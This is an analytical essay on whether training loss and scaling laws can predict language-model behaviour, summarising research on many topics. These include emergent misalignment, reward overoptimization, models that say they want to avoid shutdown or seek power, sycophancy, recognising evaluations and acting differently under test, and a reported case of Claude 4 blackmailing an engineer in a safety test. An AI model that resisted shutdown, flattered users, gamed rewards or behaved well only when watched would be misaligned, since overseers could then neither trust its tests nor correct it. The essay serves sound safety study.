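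The ordinary test contained too few such pairs to reveal the difference. If they made up one example in a thousand, the best model's advantage on them would raise its total score by less than 0.07 percentage points, and the 100 models already differed by up to 1.2 points for other reasons. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many low points that are equally easy to reach, and that chance decides which one a run reaches.

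Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study that grouped the same 100 models by whether a path could connect their parameters without crossing a region of higher loss. The groups matched almost exactly the division between models that used grammar and models that used something like the word-matching shortcut. The shape of the loss around a model therefore contained information about its rule, although the value of the loss did not.

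The experiment is limited evidence about today's models. BERT is tiny by current standards, the scores were accuracies instead of losses, and a rule for reading sentences is not a want. Variation between runs may also shrink as models grow, as it did in Zhao et al.'s seed experiments. But the BERT result does show that models trained with the same recipe and data can have nearly identical average performance and still behave very differently on inputs that the average hardly covers.

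### Narrow changes in the data and broad changes in conduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a larger effect in a much more capable model, and it was closer to what people mean by wants. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that conflicts with what the developers or users intend.

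In a control experiment, the team fine-tuned another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. Both copies learned to produce the same code, so someone who knew only how well they had learned to write it could not have predicted that one would talk about enslaving people and the other would not. Finding this difference required an evaluation with unrelated questions.

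Loss and conduct are still somewhat connected in such experiments, however. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning to see whether some runs could learn the narrow task just as well without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that had better alignment scores at a similar or lower training loss. Runs with the same data and the same loss appeared to be much alike, without the hidden variety that McCoy's team saw. The search covered only different schedules for a single fine-tuning, so other recipes could give a different answer.

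Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads a prompt, could predict its alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. They recorded these activations before the fine-tuning, using only the evaluation questions. This is a fairly detailed forecast of conduct, but the researchers had to choose the questions of interest and look inside the model as it read them.

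Pretraining data can also shape a model's conduct. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text with varying amounts of discussion about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

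A loss forecast would be a poor way to detect such a change. If one token in a thousand came from documents about AI, and two models' losses on those tokens differed by half a nat, their average losses over all tokens would differ by 0.0005 nats, a twentieth of the forecast error assumed above.

The same experiment is also the best evidence for the better version of the relevance argument, which rests on developers choosing the data. Tice's team deliberately changed the text, and conduct shifted in the direction common sense would suggest. A developer who knows this can steer the model's conduct without knowing how the network works, just as breeders learned to select for fertility. The objection refutes the claim that pretraining determines nothing about conduct.

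Even so, we cannot infer a model's conduct from its loss. Tice and colleagues measured misaligned behaviour directly to learn what their data did, and they could not have got the 9 percent figure from the loss curve. Choosing the data also does not let researchers choose all its effects. Betley's team trained a model on data about code, and the model expressed opinions about the future of humanity.

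### How far low loss makes a model human-like

Developers pretrain models on text that people wrote, so a model with a low loss must be good at predicting what people write next. It seems reasonable to infer that the model will act much as people do, and we can use the arithmetic of the loss to work out how much of that inference holds.

Suppose that in passages where somebody has made a mistake, writers describe an admission half the time and a denial half the time. The best possible predictor would give each a probability of 0.5. Model B gives the admission 0.01 and the denial 0.99. Its loss is 3.91 nats higher than the best predictor's when the text contains the admission, and 0.68 nats lower when it contains the denial. On average, model B's loss is higher by (3.91 − 0.68)/2, or about 1.61 nats, at each such token.

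That limits how common such tokens can be. Epoch AI's corrected formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.15 nats above the floor. If all of that excess came from tokens like these, they could make up at most 0.15/1.61, or about 9 percent, of the text. The same formula puts a model with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute about 0.07 nats above the floor. Even a model only 0.001 nats above the floor could differ this much from human writers at one token in every 1,600.

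A low loss rules out large departures from human text in common situations, and the lower the loss, the smaller the departures can be. This is why pretrained models write grammatical sentences about familiar things. In rare situations, the loss puts almost no limit on how far the model can depart from human text.

Even a model with no excess loss would be human-like only in that it matched the text. In this example, it would deny the mistake half the time, because half the writers describe a denial. People also write threats, frauds and stories about murderous robots, and a perfect predictor would continue each faithfully. Developers use post-training to select one sort of character from this range. Human text probably gives a model the concepts of honesty and harm, which post-training can build on, but it also gives the model the concept of getting away with wrongdoing.

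### Whether trained models converge

If models trained in similar ways always ended up nearly the same, it would hardly matter that other models with the same loss are possible. Developers could study one model's conduct and expect the next to resemble it. Simon and colleagues cite representations shared by different models as part of their evidence that a general theory is possible. Some researchers go further and suggest that models are converging on a single description of the world, because the world that produced the data has its own structure.

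There is good evidence that networks can converge on more than equal loss. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* reports that, early in training, wide networks of different widths have identical loss curves and also agree on individual test examples. For a simple image task, this held throughout training, and the networks' internal representations were consistent too. If this were true in general, equal loss would indicate equal answers, and real training would not produce many different models with the same average loss.

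But this does not hold in general. On harder tasks, including language modelling, the differences between networks of different widths grew systematically during training. Models that agree on typical inputs can also differ on others. On average, any two of McCoy's 100 models gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of the ordinary examples, whereas they would have agreed on little more than 70 percent if their mistakes had been unrelated. By the usual standard they had converged strongly, yet the same models scored anywhere from zero to 66 percent on the swapped sentences.

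Models can also converge on the same facts without converging on the same aims. Whether the bookkeeping records are gone is a fact about the world, so good models will tend to represent it in similar ways, and to represent equally well that the user has not noticed. A model needs both facts whether it is to report the loss helpfully or conceal it. Similar representations would help researchers a good deal, because a method for reading one model's internals might work on the next, but they do not show what a model will do with the facts it represents.

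Models from different companies behave alike in many ways, and this may reflect convergence in something like dispositions. It may also reflect similar data and post-training. Experiments that compare models with equal scores cannot separate these explanations, and neither is established.

### Soares's argument about what training instils

Soares gives a reason to expect a model's untested conduct to be bad, not just unknown. He argues that when developers train a mind instead of designing it, the result does not care about what they ask for, or even about what they train it to care about. He expects it to care "in weird and specific ways" about correlates of the training signal, meaning anything that went along with high scores during training. A model that scored well for honest reports might end up caring about honesty, about reports that sound contrite, or about whatever reviewers tend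 to approve. As long as these go together in training, developers can't tell from the scores which one the model cares about.

His example is the human taste for food. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but it gave people a complicated set of tastes rather than a preference for whatever food they judge best for that purpose. People like ice cream, for example, but only when it is frozen. Someone who knew the rule of natural selection exactly would have had great difficulty predicting these tastes. He compares that person to developers who know the rule of gradient descent exactly.

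Soares does not think that testing removes the problem for powerful systems. He imagines a country that tests Bob as a possible dictator by first letting him play dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up, so his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with command of an army. Soares also points out that Newtonian mechanics made an enormous number of successful predictions but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in the orbit of Mercury.

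The Newton example applies to loss laws because their success at one range of compute doesn't prove they will succeed at another. But the comparison doesn't extend to Bob's case, because a loss law makes no prediction about it, while Newton's theory did make predictions about fast spacecraft, which were wrong.

Soares's argument depends on whether the correlates that a model picks up are as unpredictable as he expects. Emergent misalignment supports him, since training on examples of insecure code produced broad hostility. But the control experiment suggests that the effect had some logic, because the hostility did not appear when users had asked for the insecure code, which makes writing it innocent. The pretraining experiment also counts against the strongest version of his view, because text about well-behaved AI made models behave better. Developers can write such text, check the model's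 answers, and try again, which evolution could not do.

None of this refutes Soares, because the experiments test today's models in settings where they have no power to endanger the world, and his claim is about future systems that do. He presents the claim as what he expects, and the least supported step in his argument is the one from "we cannot tell which correlates" to "nothing good".

### Gas laws and the content of the data

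An online forum exchange among people interested in AI safety began with a reply to the claim that humans cannot secure matrices of 175 billion numbers, the size of GPT-3. The reply compared this to saying that humans cannot secure engines containing 10²³ gas molecules. Large collections often obey laws much simpler than a list of their parts, so a large number of parameters does not by itself show that a model cannot be secured.

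Several people objected that a single parameter can matter a great deal, unlike a single molecule. One cited "super weights", individual parameters whose removal can ruin a language model's output. Another doubted that models are so sensitive in general, because a network would be very hard to train if small changes in its parameters changed its output wildly. Both points can be true, because a model can tolerate small errors in nearly all its parameters and still depend on a few of them.

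A better counterexample came from chemistry. Some substances can form more than one kind of crystal, and sometimes a more stable form appears unexpectedly and makes the old one very hard to produce again. In 1998 this happened to ritonavir, an HIV drug, whose new crystals dissolved so poorly that the manufacturer had to withdraw the capsules. Chemists knew the laws of bulk matter well but had not foreseen the new form. The person who had started the exchange agreed with most such objections and insisted only that the argument from large numbers was a bad one, which was correct.

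Participants also disagreed about what kind of laws researchers have. One observed that nearly all the results on very wide networks don't depend on the data. A theory that holds equally for sensible and random text cannot explain behaviour that arises only from sensible text. This limit also applies to muP's rescaling rule.

The reply was that mean field theory does depend on the data. *Mean field sequence* explains that this theory treats neurons somewhat like particles in a gas: each is simple, but together they produce large-scale behaviour. The sceptic answered that the data enter such theories only through coarse properties, such as their averages, spread or regularity, and that the mathematics does not distinguish intelligent text from noise. Still, the physics might carry a theory of the data over to the network, though someone would have to develop that theory separately.

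The disagreement does seem to lie there. This also shows why a theory can depend on the data and still not explain conduct. Cagnetta's theory of the loss exponent starts from measured properties of text, but swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the text leaves those properties unchanged. A theory of conduct would have to depend on features that the swap alters, such as who lies to whom and what happens to them afterwards, and nobody in the exchange claimed to have such a theory.

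Another participant pointed out that industrial chemists hold temperature and pressure steady because they want the same product every time, and the laws of bulk matter work very well under those conditions. Companies, by contrast, sell language models to work in all sorts of contexts, on longer and longer tasks, towards aims that often compete. The participant expected conduct to become harder to predict as models grow and the range of contexts widens. The company with the bookkeeping software could give its model fewer kinds of work, which would make its conduct easier to forecast but the model less useful.

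## Scaling laws for behaviour itself

Developers can measure behaviour directly instead of inferring it from loss, either across a series of models or over a growing number of requests, and fit a curve to the measurements. The resulting law would help the company with the bookkeeping software only if the measured number reflects the disposition the company cares about, the law still holds when the training method changes, and the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

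### Optimizing an imperfect reward

The oldest of these laws describes reinforcement learning that goes too far. Having people rate every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to score well with it. This score, called the proxy reward, only approximates what people want. A language model can raise it by giving better answers or by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing very long answers if the reward model overrates them.

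In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far the proxy reward diverges from the true reward. The experiment would have needed a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded both rewards.

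They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model's parameters. Either way, the answers drift from those of the original model, and the team measured the drift by the KL divergence. To calculate it, one takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become and averages this over the new model's answers. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the team fitted

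R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

R is the true reward, in standard deviations above the original model's average. The constant α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's mistakes pull it down later. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
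|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/2β, here 2, and then falls until the chosen answers are no better than random ones. The proxy reward keeps rising roughly linearly with d, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This was a real forecast, although it extended the law's own scale, d, only from about 2.4 to 3.2. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the team could predict the peak for a given size. Larger reward models had a smaller β and tolerated more optimization. The size of the language model mattered much less, and models with 1.2 billion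 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Like a loss law, this one describes an average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a true reward of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a tornado, at −0.34, and the highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.55. The curve for this one question goes up and down with no clear pattern. The "true" reward, which stands in for human judgement, makes mistakes too, since it scored the pothole above the sponge. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes approve of answers that only appear to be what they wanted.

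The law partly holds when the method changes. Reinforcement learning needed a different formula from best-of-n sampling and used far more KL divergence for the same gain, so the team warns against using KL divergence to compare methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. It replaced the true reward with the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

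A more recent study explains part of the shape. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average when n is large. The KL divergence of that choice is about ln n, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a limit that comes from the data. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and it contains no information about any others. They prove that, in their model,

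gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more optimization cannot help without more data, and the allowed KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward closely followed a + b√(ln M), with R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Using ln M instead did nearly as well there (0.990), but the square root predicted significantly better for larger proxies and noise-free labels. The returns are small, since √(ln M) increases by only 40 percent over this range. The researchers have not yet tested the law with human judges or by training a language model's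 parameters.

These laws predict how much true reward is lost when a model is trained on an imperfect reward, but not which bad habit the model will pick up. A drop of 0.25 in true reward could come from padded answers or from concealed mistakes. Gao and colleagues also excluded the case that worries Soares most, a model that deliberately manipulates the reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this, expected that the laws might break down for stronger models, and advised caution in extrapolating them.

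### The worst answer among many queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast from the small test what will happen after release. The model picks each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Every request therefore has some probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so in the test. They call this the request's elicitation probability.

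Most of these probabilities are tiny, so most of the risk from any single request comes from the few largest. Jones's team found that, in a sample of n requests, the riskiest one roughly obeys

−ln p(n) = k / n^s

where p(n) is its elicitation probability, and k and s are constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding score, with the number of requests in place of compute. The reason for expecting it comes from extreme-value statistics, the theory that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The largest values in many kinds of random samples follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, leads to the formula. The team fits the constants to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

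Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter less, and the law predicts a further drop of a quarter for every tenfold increase:

| Requests | −ln p of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
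| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

The many smaller risks also add up. If the law held for all the requests and the model answered each one once, a test with 1,000 requests would have about a 1 in 200 chance of showing the behaviour at least once. With 100,000 requests, the chance would be roughly one half, although no single request has more than a 2 percent chance. An ordinary test would therefore have given the developer almost no warning.

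Jones and colleagues first applied the method to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 requests, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extends its tail, did worse, underestimating the worst case 72 percent of the time across all test sizes, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

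A second experiment came closer to measuring dispositions. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as a sales or medical assistant. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. The team forecast the probability of that option under the most dangerous system prompt, with an average error of 0.05. In the cases that matter to a developer, where no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, the average error was 0.14. Their forecasts of how many prompts would push it above one half were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell-curve method.

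This is the best method so far for forecasting a model's behaviour from small tests, because it predicts rare events before anyone has seen them. But Jones's team extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for a billion requests would take a billion requests. They also point out that a model's answer to a two-option question may differ from what it does when it is free to act.

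The law describes requests to one finished model, so the developer has to refit it after any further training. It also assumes that later requests are of the same kind as the test requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the same assumption. It estimates each request's risk with less computation and uses the estimates to forecast the chance that at least one new request will exceed a chosen danger level. If 99.9 percent of requests stay below that level, the chance that all of 1,000 new ones do is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or 37 percent. The check used 30 percent of 7,725 requests, made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, to forecast the other 70 percent. Users do not paraphrase old requests, however, and people who want harmful output change their approach until something works.

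### Stated desires and agreement with the user

Developers need a trend across model sizes to predict how a model they haven't trained yet will behave. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such trends using 154 sets of test questions written by language models. They found that larger models more often expressed a desire to gain resources or to keep their goals from being changed. Larger models were also more likely to repeat the user's opinion back, a habit known as sycophancy. More reinforcement learning from human feedback made some results worse. For example, it made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down.

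These findings were important at the time, but a model saying it wants something is weak evidence that it does. Pretraining text includes many stories about machines that don't want to be turned off, and a larger model may express this desire more often only because it imitates those stories better. Similarly, the bookkeeping model could say that it always reports its mistakes and then hide the next one.

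Sycophancy is easier to measure because it appears in the answer itself. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy increased with size in Google's PaLM models. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased it too, and the fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters repeated the user's opinion 26 percent more often than the original. When the user gave no opinion, the models rejected simple sums that were plainly wrong, but they would accept the same sums if the user said they were right.

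The same study then reduced sycophancy with a small amount of extra fine-tuning on artificial examples in which a statement's truth did not depend on the user's opinion. A developer who had extended the upward trend to a larger model would have been right only if nobody added this step. Loss laws also need refitting when the training recipe changes, but developers rarely change a recipe to invalidate a loss law. They do change recipes to stop bad behaviour from following its trend, and a forecast that prompts a successful fix will turn out wrong.

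### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether a model's choices fit together as if it had values. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then looked for a number for each outcome, its utility, that would explain the choices. In their formula, the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between the two utilities relative to the amount of random variation. If A's utility is higher by one standard deviation of that variation, the model should choose A about 84 percent of the time.

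Utilities can be assigned only if the choices are reasonably consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A person who chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a quarter of the time. Mazeika's team found that the choices of larger and more capable models were more consistent and fitted the utility formula better. They concluded that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases of their training data. They also studied how many units of one good a model would trade for another, and tried to change the utilities by further training.

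If a model's preferences were consistent enough for a few utilities to explain thousands of choices, developers could predict its choice between outcomes they had never paired. But the test forces the model to choose, so a slight preference for one wording, repeated often enough, can look like a firm value. The trend also has a simpler explanation. Similar writers tend to rank outcomes similarly, so a model that predicts text better will give more consistent answers, whether or not the ranking guides its actions. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the utilities fitted to these answers also predict what the model does when it is given a task. The trend also gives no formula for how consistent a model of a given size will be, or which values it will have.

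### Systematic and random errors

Another attempt concerns how models fail. A model that errs in the same direction every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, and one that errs differently each time might just be unreliable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard decomposition:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose 100 bookkeeping records are missing and two models each count them twice. Model A's counts are 90 and 92, which average 91. Its squared bias is 9², or 81, and its variance is 1, so its total error is 82. Model B's counts are 91 and 109, which average 100. Its bias is zero and its variance is 81, so its total error is 81. The total errors are almost equal, but variance makes up about 1 percent of model A's and all of model B's. Hägele's team calls this share error-incoherence.

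Each model answered the same questions at least 30 times. The questions covered science and general knowledge, coding, and safety, with the safety questions taken from the 2022 collection by Perez's group. Across these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

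The team fitted a separate power law to each part of the error to find out which would dominate in very large models. Suppose bias² and variance both start at 1, that bias² falls with model size to the power 0.5, and that variance falls with model size to the power 0.3. In a model 100 times as large, bias² is 0.10 and variance is 0.25. The total error has fallen from 2 to 0.35, but the incoherent share, which is the part due to variance, has risen from 50 to 71 percent. The team found a similar pattern when it trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. As the networks grew, their aim at the right point improved faster than the consistency of their steps.

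From this, Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics disputed that inference within days. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM points out that incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent by this definition, but it hardly ever fails. He also disputes their reading of the evidence on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. He adds that a small model that consistently gets a search wrong lacks the ability to do better, so its errors aren't evidence of what it is trying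 to do.

A reply from the researchers' side accepted some of this, including that a more exact name would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency" and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superhuman systems. The current version of the paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

The finding about longer reasoning holds up better, but its cause is uncertain. Hägele's team compared short and long attempts at the same question and found more incoherence in the long ones, with similar accuracy. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests a cause unrelated to the models, which is that a long argument can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure mixes failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

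As a measure of dispositions, the decomposition has a more basic limit, because bias only exists relative to a correct answer. For open-ended safety questions that had no correct answer, the team could measure only how much the answers varied. The decomposition also repeats the same prompt, so it cannot detect a consistent pattern across different prompts. For example, a bookkeeping model that always reports a mistake when someone is likely to check, and never otherwise, would show no error in a test where someone is always likely to check.

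Hägele and colleagues worry about consistent errors that come from a badly chosen training objective. Overoptimization against a reward model produces such errors because it shifts every answer towards what the reward model scores too highly.

### Recognizing a test

All these measurements could go wrong if the model recognizes a test and acts differently in it. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried to fit a scaling law to this ability in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They examined 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on contrasting examples of tests and ordinary use, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction inside the network, called a probe. They scored 400 new prompts by how far the activations pointed in that direction, and checked how well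 the scores separated tests from ordinary requests.

Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt of the other. A probe that cannot tell the two kinds apart gets 0.5. They reported that the distance from 0.5 grew with model size as a power law, and that this would allow forecasts of deceptive behaviour in larger models. But they showed a smoothed trend line and gave no exponent, so the trend cannot be extrapolated precisely. They used the best layer of each model, which slightly favours large models because those have more layers to choose from. They also left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, saying that these might have seen test questions in training.

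Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen back, with six models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and also tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and two of Meta's Llama 3.2. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt was a test, which a model that guesses gets right half the time:

| Model | Parameters | Probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
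|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The Qwen results go up and down, and the Gemma results fall with size on both measures. Two checks found no sign of memorized test questions. The strongest probe signal, 0.873, came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that did no better than chance when asked. Manek's models mostly differ from those in the earlier study, and none has more than 32 billion parameters, so the results do not show what happens in much larger models. But they do show that four families that seem to lie on one curve are not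 enough to establish a general law.

Both studies detect whether information about testing is present in the network. As Manek notes, finding it there does not show that the model uses it. A model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart and still treat them alike. The probe may also respond to something simpler, such as the usual style of test questions.

Even a well-fitted scaling law for behaviour can mislead if models act differently when they recognize a test. Suppose three models of increasing size all hide their mistakes 20 percent of the time in real use, but only 2 percent of the time when they recognize a test. The smallest recognizes 10 percent of tests, the next 50 percent and the largest 90 percent. A developer who tests them will measure rates of 18.2, 11 and 3.8 percent. Behaviour will appear to improve with scale, and extending the trend would give a reassuring forecast for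 the next model, although behaviour in real use has not changed. Jones and colleagues propose building tests from past requests by real users, mainly so that the tests resemble later use. This would also make tests harder to recognize, but the developer would still need a way to check whether the model had recognized them.

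## What developers forecast before release and what they learn from tests

Developers would have much less reason to test a model before release if they knew in advance how it would behave. Their testing is therefore some evidence of what they cannot forecast, though a careful company also tests things it is fairly sure of.

OpenAI had an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss soon after the training run began. After the run, it spent eight months on safety research, testing and revision before releasing the model in March 2023, and it asked more than 50 outside experts to try to make the model misbehave. Post-training made GPT-4 more factual and better at behaving as OpenAI wanted, but the pretrained model did just as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The loss forecast covered pretraining, which gave GPT-4 most of its exam ability, while much of the later work went into its behavior.

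OpenAI also learned what GPT-4 could do by testing it. GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th. Both models got 2 out of 5 on an English literature exam, and GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on one mathematics contest, slightly below GPT-3.5's 36. OpenAI published no forecast for any of these tests.

The GPT-4 team called accurate forecasts of future capabilities important for safety. It planned to register capability forecasts before training large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI followed this plan, because a company can register forecasts without publishing them.

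### Developers on their own understanding

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) is the best-known admission by the head of an AI company that developers do not fully understand their models. According to Axios, he called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Axios reported that no AI company disputed the general point, though they argued that people can control or trust a technology without fully understanding it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company "certainly" had not solved interpretability. Anthropic could not fully explain why Claude 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer in a safety test with fictional emails.

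That article quotes a passage in which OpenAI's researchers say they lack human-understandable explanations for particular outputs, but ChatGPT wrote the passage. Someone at OpenAI confirmed that it was accurate, but it is still weaker evidence than a statement from the researchers themselves.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) supports both sides of the dispute. He writes that AI systems get "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add compute and training tasks. He also describes training a model to follow instructions as "more an art than a science". These statements are compatible because the first is about ability and the second about behavior. The first seems too strong for individual tests, many of which show no clean trend, but more plausible for broad skills over several years.

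Amodei uses the same unpredictability against pessimists who argue from general principles that training will inevitably produce models that seek power. He says that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out wrong, and how hard it is to predict a model's behaviour from first principles. If he is right, developers can't dismiss the danger on theoretical grounds either. Amodei accepts this, regards misalignment as a real risk, and warns that a problem could arise in training without showing up in tests or small-scale use.

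Statements like these should be discounted somewhat. Anthropic runs a large interpretability programme and has an interest in people thinking it urgent, and describing AI as mysterious can also help advertise it. Some of the quotations also concern other gaps in knowledge. When Altman wrote in September 2026 that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as Axios reported, he was talking about the effects of very capable AI, which could be unclear even if researchers understood what every parameter does.

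### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Lawmakers also need to decide which models deserve scrutiny before anyone knows what those models will do, so they have used compute as a proxy. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers above the threshold must, among other duties, report serious safety incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses both laws' definitions to determine which models it covers.

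Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so the European threshold is about 17 times higher. At 20 tokens per parameter, a developer would reach it with a model of about 290 billion parameters. The same ratio would reach the Californian threshold at about 910 billion parameters, not counting post-training compute. The two models would have losses of about 1.91 and 1.88 nats by Epoch AI's corrected formula.

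Compute is a practical basis for these thresholds because a developer knows its compute budget before training starts, and an inspector can check it without running the model. Under the loss laws, more compute also gives a lower loss, other things being equal, and usually more ability. But those laws give no reason to think that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP. Better training methods can also produce the same ability with compute below the threshold. Similarly, writing out the steps let a small LaMDA model improve at long sums with a tiny fraction of GPT-3's compute. The thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but they provide very little information about what an examination will find.

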